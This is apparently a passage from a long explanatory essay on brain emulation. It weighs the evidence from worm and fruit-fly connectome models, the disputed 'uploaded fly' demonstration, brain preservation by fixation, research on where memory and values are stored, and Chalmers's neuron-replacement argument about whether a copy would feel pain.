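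Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, although neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slow influences that make neurons more or less excitable. A model of the worm without neuropeptides would therefore lose some of the signals that drive activity from moment to moment, as well as any slower, mood-like effects.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The engineered worms moved at a fifth of normal speed or less when free. The same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next, and some of the mismatch could come from wrong assumptions in the simulation, although the missing responses between wired neurons and the responses to RID don't depend on it. Randi and colleagues also point out that chemicals can spread across a worm's small head very quickly, and that larger brains might limit how fast and how far they spread. The result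 is therefore weaker evidence about people than about worms.

The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It represents 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The neurons control a soft body with 96 muscles and respond to the body's surroundings. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. When the team removed its synapses or the fine branches of its neurons, it could no longer move forward properly.

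So the simulated worm depends on its wiring. But the team checked its single-neuron models against recordings from only five neurons and inferred its models of the others from similar cells. It also adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, so the resemblance is a weaker test of the model. The model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and produces only one kind of behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

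*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a smaller model, of the neurons that determine whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Activating the modelled neurons one at a time produced a map like the 2023 atlas. Without a stimulus, the neurons for forward crawling settled at higher activity than those for backward crawling, which fits other evidence that the worm's network is biased towards forward movement.

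Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. Their networks can predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. The group estimates that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### From a fly's wiring to a running model

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the connectome of one female fly's brain into a working model in about the simplest way possible.

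1. They included all 127,400 neurons that human proofreaders had checked, with the number of synapses between each pair.
2. They labelled each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory, meaning that its spikes make other neurons more likely or less likely to fire. The labels came from software that predicts a neuron's neurotransmitter from the appearance of its synapses.
3. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, taken from earlier work on flies. Each one rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45, and then returns to rest.
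4. They set the strength of each connection to the number of synapses, times +1 or −1 for the label, times a single constant for the whole brain.
5. They chose that constant, 0.275 millivolts, so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

This kind of model is called "leaky integrate-and-fire", because each neuron adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards rest. If v is a neuron's voltage and g is the input it is currently receiving, then

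dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, so an input fades faster than its effect on the voltage. Whenever an upstream neuron fires, g jumps by the strength of that connection. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must activate at once to make a resting neuron fire.

Nothing happens in the model until someone activates part of it. To simulate the taste of sugar, the team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at a chosen rate and recorded which other neurons fired over the next second. They could also silence any neuron and see what changed.

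The team looked mainly at a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, which indicates that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. The comparison somewhat favors the real wiring, though, because the team had tuned the constant to this response and does not report retuning it for the shuffled versions.

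The better evidence comes from predictions about responses the team had not used for tuning. They activated 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region in the model, one type at a time, then used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them did. The model was right about 95 percent of the types, although guessing "no effect" every time would have been right about 87 percent. Of all 164 predictions the team could check, 91 percent were right, or 84 percent if this experiment is excluded.

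One of the model's correct predictions was surprising. A little-understood group of taste neurons responds to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that their activity attracts flies. In the model, activating these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both results.

The team then used the model, without refitting it, to study grooming. When dust or touch stimulates a fly's antennae, the fly wipes them with its front legs. Starting only from the touch-sensitive neurons and the neurons that carry the command to groom, the model identified the main cells that earlier experiments had found between them. It also predicted that one group of touch neurons would fail to activate a cell it connects to directly, apparently because other neurons block the signal. Recordings confirmed the failure, but nobody has yet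 tested the explanation.

The model handled inhibitory neurons badly because every modelled neuron is silent until something excites it, and suppressing a silent neuron has no effect. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which living flies need in order to start feeding on sugar. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides. They tested this by disrupting, in Usnea alone, a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides. The flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

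The model has no neuropeptides, gap junctions or lasting internal states. It treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells, which leaves out most of those chemicals' distinctive effects. Some of its successes also depend on the assumption that the neurotransmitter glutamate, which can either excite or suppress neurons in flies, always suppresses them. When the team reversed this assumption, bitter tastes no longer blocked feeding in the model.

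Wiring predicts much in the fly and little in the worm, partly because most worm neurons don't produce spikes and the worm relies heavily on neuropeptides. But the tests also differed a lot. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied fly circuits, and they warn that their model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. A fly model might do just as badly if it were tested the way the worm was.

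### A model of fly vision

Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system, also in 2024. They used the wiring to decide which neurons connect, then trained the model by adjusting its neurons' unknown properties until it detected motion well. The model covers 64 cell types, repeated across the visual field to make tens of thousands of neurons.

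Many settings could solve the same task, so the team trained 50 versions of the model. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the activity in all of them agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 earlier studies of living flies. The versions correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells, which biologists already knew as the fly's motion detectors, and suggested that some other cells detect motion too. The match to the recordings is impressive because the team trained the model on a task and did no further fitting.

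Other researchers have found limits to this kind of prediction. Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford University recorded from many cell types in one part of the fly's visual system and found that cells with similar connections did not necessarily respond to similar things. Clandinin compares connectome models to a pointillist painting, which gives a good picture from a distance but can't be trusted dot by dot. The visual model also repeats a typical circuit across the eye, so it does not reproduce any particular fly's visual system.

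### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, posted a video of a virtual fly walking across a sandpit towards slices of banana, stopping on the way to wipe dust off its antennae. A panel beside the fly showed a glowing brain. A couple of days later the chief executive, Michael Andregg, told his followers that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, a claim that millions of people saw.

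Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it worked. The company combined the feeding and grooming model, the visual model and NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body with 87 joints. Philip Shiu, the first author of the 2024 brain model, is now Eon's head of engineering. The system repeats the same cycle every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Food activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
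2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through its roughly 140,000 neurons.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons, most of which are descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain to the body.
4. Controllers turn those readings into movement, which changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

The team picked the output neurons by hand, based on earlier research into their functions. Two of them steer, one sets the walking speed, a few trigger grooming and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which work in groups. The team also set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and Eon Systems admits some of these choices were fairly arbitrary.

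The brain model sends a command, something like "faster" or "turn left", and a controller trained in advance to imitate a real fly's walk works out the leg movements. A living fly does this largely with its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, which the model lacks. Most of the glowing activity in the video came from the visual model. The company calls that activity "decorative", and it had little influence on what the fly did.

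Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair if the goal is to predict where the fly goes, but it also means that the fly's equivalent of the engine has not been copied.

The company is much more careful in its explanation than in its announcement. It says the model largely lacks things that change how a real fly responds, including hunger, fullness, arousal, mating state, recent experience, hormones and learning. It also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

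Neuroscientists still objected. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with a built-in controller for walking and grooming can hide almost any fault in the simulated brain that directs it, because the controller could turn even random signals into passable steps. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that the virtual world may have been so simple that the fly had only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

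Turaga made a similar point in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model did better than a random network. Shiu partly agreed, telling the magazine that the model was not a full copy of a fly and that he would prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

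The walk did not come from the connectome on either account of how it was engineered. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to join the parts together, but Eon describes connections chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation.

The critics are right about the walking, but the brain model did link sugar to feeding and dust to grooming, through circuits that Shiu and his colleagues had already tested against living flies. The video adds almost nothing to that evidence, because a programmer could replace the whole brain model with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if food is within reach, otherwise walk towards the food) and produce much the same video.

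### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington made this objection concrete. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained the result to walk.

The team simulated all 302 worm neurons, set the connection strengths according to the number of synapses, and kept them fixed. The virtual fly had 148 sensors that reported the position and movement of its body. The team assigned these signals at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that normally detects a chemical might receive the angle of a knee. They placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the 42 motors that moved the fly's legs. They trained only this network, using deep reinforcement learning, to match recordings of real flies walking.

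The creature walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. The worm's neurons were rhythmically active during walking, but only because the signals from the moving legs were rhythmic. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the walk. They think the worm's wiring only supplied a varied mix of signals that the trained network could combine into the right movements, and that a randomly connected network would have done just as well.

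They did not test that last claim. The journal eLife, which publishes reviewers' comments alongside a paper, called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic point "solid", but asked for more analysis and a fuller description of the methods. One reviewer wanted the team to repeat the experiment with a random network and with a shuffled version of the worm's wiring. Two others pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network might have been using a real feature of the worm's circuits. One of these two suspected that the same result would be harder to get with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

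That reviewer also asked how the team would have known the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors correctly, the walk would have looked the same, and many people would have taken it as a success.

The sphinx shows that a realistic walk is not evidence that Eon's brain model was good, and the missing controls matter less for that limited purpose. It does not show that the model was useless. The sphinx also differs from Eon's system, which, according to the company, had no trained network between the brain and the controllers.

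### The male fly and the video games

One obvious weakness of Eon's fly was that it had no nerve cord. The male fly connectome of September 2026, which Google produced with Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, includes the cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts the number of connections at 125 million. In principle, a modeller can now follow a signal from the eye through the brain to the neurons that move the legs.

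The male map also bears on inborn drives, because it lets researchers compare the wiring of male and female flies, which court and fight differently. Janelia describes this as the first chance to compare both sexes' wiring in an animal with complex social behaviour. One type of neuron, for example, has two extra branches in the male. Such differences could help explain which behaviours a fly is capable of, but they are less likely to explain why the same male courts eagerly on one occasion and ignores a female on another.

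People online have also used this map to make a simulated fly brain "play" video games. Gizmodo (2026) reported that Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, was training one to play the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulated sensory neurons, and software translated the resulting activity into button presses. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, connected the brain to *Super Mario 64*, and Mario jumped about and repeatedly ran into walls. Others made the fly walk around in *Minecraft* or strike poses to musical tones.

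Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most lacked a working loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one popular video, in which the fly plays a rhythm game called *Beat Saber*, acknowledged that the system was overtrained on one song and could not play others. The system made little use of its visual input. In some projects, the skill came from a flexible trained network placed on top of the connectome, as with the sphinx, and in others it came from training the connectome's own connections until the game went well.

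Wormuth tried to include learning in the project by having the program stimulate two dopamine neurons whenever the player took damage. In a living brain, dopamine can change the strength of synapses and so alter what the animal does next time. A connectome contains the dopamine neurons and their connections but no rule for how synapses change, so the programmer has to supply one.

### What came across

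The table sets out which features of a fly the models reproduced, and how.

| Feature | Reproduced? | Source of the result, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar | Yes | Wiring, with one constant tuned to this response |
| Bitter taste blocking that response | Yes | Wiring, provided that glutamate suppresses neurons |
| Touch on the antennae triggering the command to groom | Yes | Wiring |
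| Detecting visual motion | Yes | Wiring, plus training on a motion task |
| Moving the legs to walk | In appearance only | A separate controller or network trained on real flies |
| Hunger and thirst | No | The user sets how strongly the taste neurons fire |
| Arousal and hormones | No | The models leave out the chemistry |
| Learning from experience | No | The connections stay fixed while the model runs |

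The successes are mostly short routes from a sensation to an action. Feeding shows most clearly how such a route differs from a drive. A fly extends its proboscis to sugar when it is hungry but may not when it is full. Shiu and colleagues had found earlier that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons they connect to. In the model, the user sets the firing rate of those sensing neurons, so eating never makes the modelled fly full and hunger never sends it looking for food.

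Adding a simple version of hunger might be easy. A programmer could create a variable that rises with time, falls with each meal and controls how strongly the sugar neurons fire. But the programmer would take the idea for this variable from experiments on living flies and would choose its value at any moment, because the scan would supply neither.

It is also unclear whether the models copied anything about the individual whose brain was sliced. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that these can persist for days. The 2024 predictions came from one fly's wiring, but the team checked them against the behaviour of other flies. The predictions' success suggests the model captured something flies have in common. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model is a step towards a species-generic emulation,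 although it covers far too little behaviour to count as one.

### Why lifelike behaviour is weak evidence

How much a behaviour reveals about a model depends on how likely it would be if the model were wrong. Let C be the hypothesis that a model has copied the relevant workings of a brain, and let B be some behaviour it produces. The evidence changes the odds on C by the factor

P(B | C) / P(B | not C)

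If both probabilities are close to 1, the factor is also close to 1, and watching the behaviour should hardly change anyone's mind. Walking in the digital sphinx is an example, because a body with a well-trained controller will probably walk whether its brain is a faithful copy, a worm's or a random network.

The shuffling test on the fly's feeding circuit is much more useful, because it gives a ratio of about 100. Tuning inflates that figure, and the test shows only that the wiring matters for this one response. Still, unlike the film of a fly eating banana, it is some evidence that the model works as it does because of how the fly's neurons connect.

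People may find this hard to keep in mind, because they are used to judging animals by their movements. A real fly that cleans its antennae almost certainly has a fly's nervous system, so the inference is safe. It stops being safe once engineers can train a system to produce the movement directly. The same applies to apparent distress. A virtual fly that backs away from a bitter taste could be following a reflex or a line of code, and neither establishes that the taste feels bad to it. (Whether a modelled animal should have any protection while people remain unsure is a separate question.)

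The Carboncopies Foundation argues that researchers should judge an emulation by whether its internal activity corresponds to that of the living animal, including when the animal isn't performing a task. One of its proposed tests uses the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks the direction the fly is facing. As the fly turns, a patch of activity moves around the ring. A virtual fly could turn well without this patch, so its turning would prove little, but researchers could check whether the patch appears in the model and moves correctly.

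This test is feasible. Shiu and colleagues cite an earlier model, similar in design to their own, that accurately reproduced the activity of the compass circuit. Although this circuit only keeps track of a direction, the result is better evidence of copying than any of the videos.

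## The preserved human brain: are memories and values stored in fixed structure?

The fly's wiring diagram came from a dead brain that researchers had chemically fixed, sliced and photographed. Some people hope to have their own brains fixed when they die, so that somebody can later scan the brain and bring the person back as an emulation. Practitioners call this kind of long-term preservation "biostasis".

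The fly models reproduced reflexes that flies share, but a preserved person would want her own memories back, and presumably her values too. Unless someone had recorded her brain's activity while she was alive, everything specific to her brain would have to come from the fixed tissue.

### What fixation keeps and loses

In the best-tested method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, technicians pump a preservative called glutaraldehyde through the brain's blood vessels. Within minutes it links neighbouring proteins together, which kills the cells but holds most of their contents in place. The technicians then add antifreeze, to keep ice from tearing the cells, and cool the brain until it solidifies like glass.

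In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) expect the results in the table if the procedure starts immediately after death. Several of them work for organisations that preserve brains.

| Part of the brain | After fixation and cooling |
|---|---|
| Cell membranes and synapses | Intact in a pig's brain; nobody has shown this for a whole human brain |
| Proteins | Mostly present and in place, though their shapes may change |
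| DNA and RNA | Mostly present, but bound so tightly that ordinary sequencing fails |
| Fats | Mostly present |
| Ions and other small molecules | Moved or washed away |
| Electrical activity | Gone |

Fixation would lose the exact pattern of chemical activity in the chess player's brain at death. It should keep the neurons that release dopamine and the receptors that respond to it. If the exact activity doesn't matter, as predicted in the Oxford roadmap, a modeller could then restart the copy from typical levels of activity.

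A scan can also miss things that the tissue still contains. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electron microscopy, the usual way to map wiring, reveals little about receptor types, ion channels or which neurotransmitter a cell uses. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until synapses are visible under a light microscope, and can also label some of these molecules.

The strongest evidence for the method is a preserved pig brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* reports that the team behind the method won a prize for preserving the connections throughout a large mammal's brain. The judges examined samples from many regions and checked that they could follow nerve fibres without a break.

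Human brains are harder to preserve, partly because the law makes technicians wait until a person is legally dead. Once the heart stops, the brain's blood vessels soon become difficult to pump fluid through. Future Timeline (2026) reported that pig experiments by the company Nectome put the limit at about 14 minutes. A commenter on *Less Dead*, a post introducing Nectome's service, pointed out that the study used only five pigs and that the first two attempts failed because of a misplaced tube. Nectome had not yet preserved any people at that point.

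A cheaper method is to soak the brain in preservative. The fluid's depth grows with the square root of time, so reaching twice as deep takes four times as long. Preserving a human brain this way can take weeks or months, and its inner regions may decay before the fluid reaches them. These regions include much of the striatum, which is important for habit and reward, so a badly fixed brain might preserve more of the chess player's knowledge of openings than of her gambling habit.

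### The deep-cooling argument

Much of the case for preservation is based on surgery to repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart. Surgeons sometimes cool the patient to around 20°C or below and stop the blood flow. If the brain gets cold enough, its electrical activity stops. Patients still have their memories when they wake up, so those memories cannot have existed only as a continuous pattern of neural firing.

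Percy, Widman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, interviewed 29 such patients, and people who knew them, about their daily lives and work. They concluded that the operation had fully preserved the patients' cognitive abilities. A study summarised in CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* tested patients before and after surgery. Of the 29 who had the deep cooling, 11 showed some decline afterwards, including in types of memory. But so did 13 of the 33 who had surgery without it, so the cooling probably didn't cause the decline.

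The brain can remain active during these operations. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that 75 to 88 percent of patients still have detectable brain activity at 20°C. In one study, patients had to be cooled to 12.7°C before more than 95 percent of them had none. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, got usable recordings from nine patients and saw slow waves in three of them while blood flow was stopped. It is hard to know what these waves were, because the recordings came from a strip of electrodes on the forehead and those of all three patients were flat in the minutes before and after.

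The argument should therefore rely on the patients whose brains did go silent, and interviews with a whole group can't identify them. Still, it's hard to see how a few slow waves could carry a lifetime of memories. Other evidence suggests that old memories need little upkeep. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie cite work on drugs that stop cells from making proteins. The drugs disrupt a memory if given to an animal around the time of learning, but don't affect recall if given six or more days later.

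The operation does not show which lasting feature of the brain holds the memories. A cooled brain keeps its synapses, its proteins and nearly everything else inside its cells, and any of these could hold them. It might not keep every synapse, though, because many sit on tiny bumps called dendritic spines, which disappear when researchers chill hippocampal tissue and return when they warm it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors write that the spines return to the same places, but according to the title of the study they cite, spines "proliferate excessively" on rewarming. If the same thing happens in patients, the exact positions of the spines can't be the only record of what a person remembers.

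Deep cooling is also much gentler than fixation. Surgeons stop blood flow for at most 30 to 40 minutes, the safe limit given in *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery*, and living cells then restart brain activity on their own. Fixed cells never restart, so a modeller would have to work out from a scan what they would have done.

### What neuroscientists think

In 2016 a group of memory researchers wrote that there was "a clear consensus" that the brain keeps memories in specific groups of synapses. The claim appeared in a collection that opens with Poo's *What is memory?*. To see whether other scientists agreed, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference.

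About 70 percent of survey respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". But only 46 percent thought that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory, such as a password or a route through a maze, from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure that included every biomolecule. When asked what else someone might need to read the memory, 47 percent chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43 percent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

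The respondents also disagreed about how detailed the snapshot must be. Most said that structures about 500 nanometres across matter and that the arrangement of atoms within molecules does not. They reached no consensus on the scales in between, although a majority thought that reading the snapshot would require the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some cases. This can be consistent with the 70 percent figure, because a synapse's strength depends partly on which receptors it contains.

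Survey respondents gave a median probability of 41 percent that a brain preserved perfectly with glutaraldehyde and cold would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, though their answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median probability that an emulation would accurately reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour was 40 percent if modellers had activity recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 percent if they also had recordings from the same individual.

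The memory specialists were less hopeful about decoding than the conference group, with a median estimate of 30 percent against 50 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few specialists the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the others responded to the invitation. The invitation described the subject only as the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited the number who took part out of an interest in preservation. The survey's designers did have an interest in preservation. Kendziorra runs a biostasis company, McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on why and how people should abolish death.

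### What practitioners think

People who work in biostasis are more optimistic. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of them in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. On average, they gave a 62 percent chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive any of the people preserved by 2025, assuming civilisation and the storage companies last long enough. They also accepted the synaptic view of memory more often, at 81 percent.

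Their 62 percent is not directly comparable with the neuroscientists' 40 percent. It concerns people preserved under real and often bad conditions, but success with a few of them would be enough. The group also had strong reasons to be hopeful, since some earn their living from preservation or research on it, and presumably few people join the field thinking it will fail. The published report acknowledges both problems.

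Their doubts are more informative because they conflict with their interests. On average, they estimated a 38 percent chance that current methods would lose too much of a person even under ideal conditions. Four of them said that no measurement of a preserved brain could convince them that it still held the person's identity and most long-term memories. One wanted experiments showing that preserved connections accompany preserved memories in mammals.

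### Memory inside the neuron

A minority of researchers think that the brain stores some memories in molecules inside neurons. The best-known advocate is the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who bases his case on animals' ability to remember quantities. A desert ant can wander in search of food and then walk straight home, so it must keep a running total of distances and directions. A computer would write such a number into memory and read it back later. Gallistel argues that a synapse is badly suited to this, because its strength blends the effects of many past signals and no later process can separate them. A molecule could hold a number in a more readable form, much as DNA holds a sequence.

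He often cites an experiment on ferrets that Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues published in 2014. They stimulated the fibres leading to a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, then sent a second signal after a fixed fraction of a second. After training, the cell paused its firing at about the right time for that delay. The input was a steady train of pulses, and the team had blocked signals from neighbouring inhibitory cells, so the timing seemed to come from inside the neuron.

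In 2018, David Glanzman's laboratory reported giving sea slugs electric shocks, which made them withdraw for longer when touched. The team then injected RNA from these slugs into others that had received no shocks, and those slugs began to withdraw for longer too.

Those who think synapses store memories have reasonable replies to both results. Timing a delay of less than a second is a specialised task, and a cell that can do it may play no part in remembering an event such as a wedding. The slugs had learned only to startle more easily, and RNA could cause that by making their neurons more excitable, without carrying a record of any experience. There is also direct evidence that synapses store memories. Researchers have made mice recall a fear by activating particular neurons, and have damaged a learned skill by shrinking the synapses that mice strengthened while learning it.

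Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* and found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive proof is still missing. Both views can be partly right, because molecules inside a cell help maintain the strength of its synapses.

If Gallistel is right that memories are stored in molecules inside neurons, a copy made from wiring alone would lack a great deal. Mandelbaum uses the same idea to argue against such copies. The preserved brain would lose less, because fixation keeps most proteins and RNA roughly in place. But these molecules would be hard to read, because nobody knows which ones to look for and an electron microscope would not show their sequences. If the memory depended on a protein's exact shape, the glutaraldehyde might already have altered it.

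### From memories to values

The evidence so far is about memory. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues used passwords and mazes as their examples, and even their question about emulation required only that the copy reproduce the original's memory. They did not ask the neuroscientists whether a preserved brain would still contain attachments, such as a person's love for her daughter.

It probably would, if the brain holds such an attachment in much the same way as a memory. The chess player learned to love her daughter through years of experience, and the love persists through every night of sleep, so something lasting in her brain must support it. Percy and colleagues' interviews offer a little direct evidence, since relatives would probably have mentioned it if a patient had come home from deep cooling indifferent to them. But the interviewers asked about activities and work, and there were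 only 29 patients.

Animal experiments suggest that a memory and the feeling attached to it are partly separate. In 2014 Roger Redondo, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues labelled neurons in the hippocampus that were active while male mice received shocks in a particular place. They later reactivated those neurons with light while the mice spent time with females. Before this, activating the neurons had made the mice move away, but afterwards it attracted them. The switch did not work with neurons labelled in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. A damaged or incomplete copy might therefore recognise the chess player's daughter and remember her birthday but feel differently about her.

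Convictions are further from anything researchers have tested in mice. The chess player's belief in fair play is not a record of one event, and nobody has located such a belief in any brain. It has lasted for decades, which is a good reason to think it depends on lasting structure. But it is an inference that the belief depends on the same kind of structure as her memory of an opening, and that a scan good enough to capture the opening would also capture the belief.

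Many inborn drives depend instead on circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes largely lay out before the animal has learned anything. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate a small group of hypothalamic neurons in well-fed mice. The mice began to eat within minutes, without training. Byrnes has proposed that the cortex and several other regions learn during life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the basic rewards and punishments that guide the learning.

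If he is right, a copy needs both parts. A model of the cortex alone might know everything the chess player knew about food and company and have no appetite for either. Fixation should preserve the drive circuits as well as it preserves any others. Where the scan was poor, modellers could perhaps fill the gaps from other people's brains, because these circuits are likely to be similar from one person to the next, but the copy would then have somebody else's appetites, or an average of many people's. (Drugs and surgery can change drives in living people too.)

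Moods often depend on the body. A person whose thyroid gland produces too little hormone can become slow and depressed, and hormone tablets can restore her energy. A brain preserved without its body lacks the gland, and technicians wash out the blood, which carries the hormone. The brain's receptors for the hormone would remain, but the copy's simulated body would have to supply the hormone, and the wrong amount could make a normally patient person irritable.

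Brain damage provides the clearest evidence that character depends on particular tissue. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. These patients were more willing than other people to approve of acts such as smothering a baby to save a group in hiding. They answered much as others did on dilemmas that arouse less emotion.

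In 2003 Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a schoolteacher who developed sexual urges towards children as a tumour grew in a nearby region. The urges went away when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when it regrew. He said he knew acting on the urges was wrong, so the tumour seems to have given him a compulsion, or weakened his control over one, more than it changed his values.

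These cases show that a person needs the tissue to judge or behave as before, but not that it stores the person's values, because damage can also stop someone from using values stored elsewhere. The teacher's earlier conduct returned once the pressure was gone, so whatever supported it had presumably survived.

Relatives seem to care more about such changes than about forgetting. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols published a study of 248 people whose family members had one of three degenerative diseases. Changes in moral character best predicted whether a patient seemed like a different person, and memory loss had little effect. A copy with excellent memory but altered values might therefore disappoint relatives who had hoped to get the person back.

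Preserved brains also usually come from people who were old or dying. The practitioners' average estimate was a 27 percent chance that brain damage before death would by itself prevent revival. Frontotemporal dementia, one of the diseases in the 2015 study, can make a kind person callous. If that person's brain were preserved at the end of the illness, an accurate emulation would be callous too. To restore the earlier personality, a modeller would have to infer it from the damaged tissue.

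## Neurons replaced one by one: would the copy feel anything?

A copy's pain would be harder to verify than its callousness, which would show in how it treated people. A copy of the chess player could wince, complain of back pain and ask for painkillers exactly as she does, and someone could still doubt that it felt anything. Level 6b of Sandberg and Bostrom's hierarchy concerns this doubt.

The best-known argument that the copy would feel pain is in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a headache. Chalmers defends a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what a system's parts do and how they affect one another, whatever they are made of. If he is right, a good enough emulation of someone in pain would be in pain too.

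### The argument

Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip takes in the electrical and chemical signals its neuron used to receive, computes how the neuron would have responded, and sends out that response. Neighbouring chips can exchange digital signals directly, so by the end no biochemistry is left. If other brain cells matter, chips replace those too.

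His main example is a man at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms, but the man also has a throbbing headache. The argument applies to the chess player's back pain as follows.

1. Suppose that a silicon version of the chess player would feel no pain, even though its parts affected one another exactly as her neurons do.
2. Surgeons could turn her into that version one neuron at a time. Because each chip does its neuron's job, she would talk, move and complain about her back in the same way at every stage.
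3. She is in severe pain at the start and, by assumption, in none at the end. The pain must therefore either stop suddenly at some replacement or fade over many.
4. A sudden stop is implausible. Swapping one neuron would end a severe pain, and swapping it back would restore it. Surgeons could even replace that neuron a few molecules at a time, and then a few molecules would make all the difference.
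5. Fading is implausible too. Halfway through, she would feel only a twinge but would sincerely say that the pain was severe. She would be thinking as clearly as ever and be completely wrong about what she felt.
6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore probably false, and the silicon version would be in pain.

Chalmers's argument is about what is likely under the actual laws of nature. He accepts that a silicon person without feelings is logically possible.

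The argument shows at most that the silicon version feels something. To argue that it feels the same thing, Chalmers adds a switch. Suppose that silicon turned the chess player's burning pain into an itch. Ten unnoticeable steps could not add up to so large a change, so two stages in the series that differed by no more than a tenth of the brain would have to feel noticeably different. Surgeons could install the chips for that tenth as a backup and flip between them and the neurons. Each flip would turn burning into itching or back again, but she would not notice, even while paying full attention.

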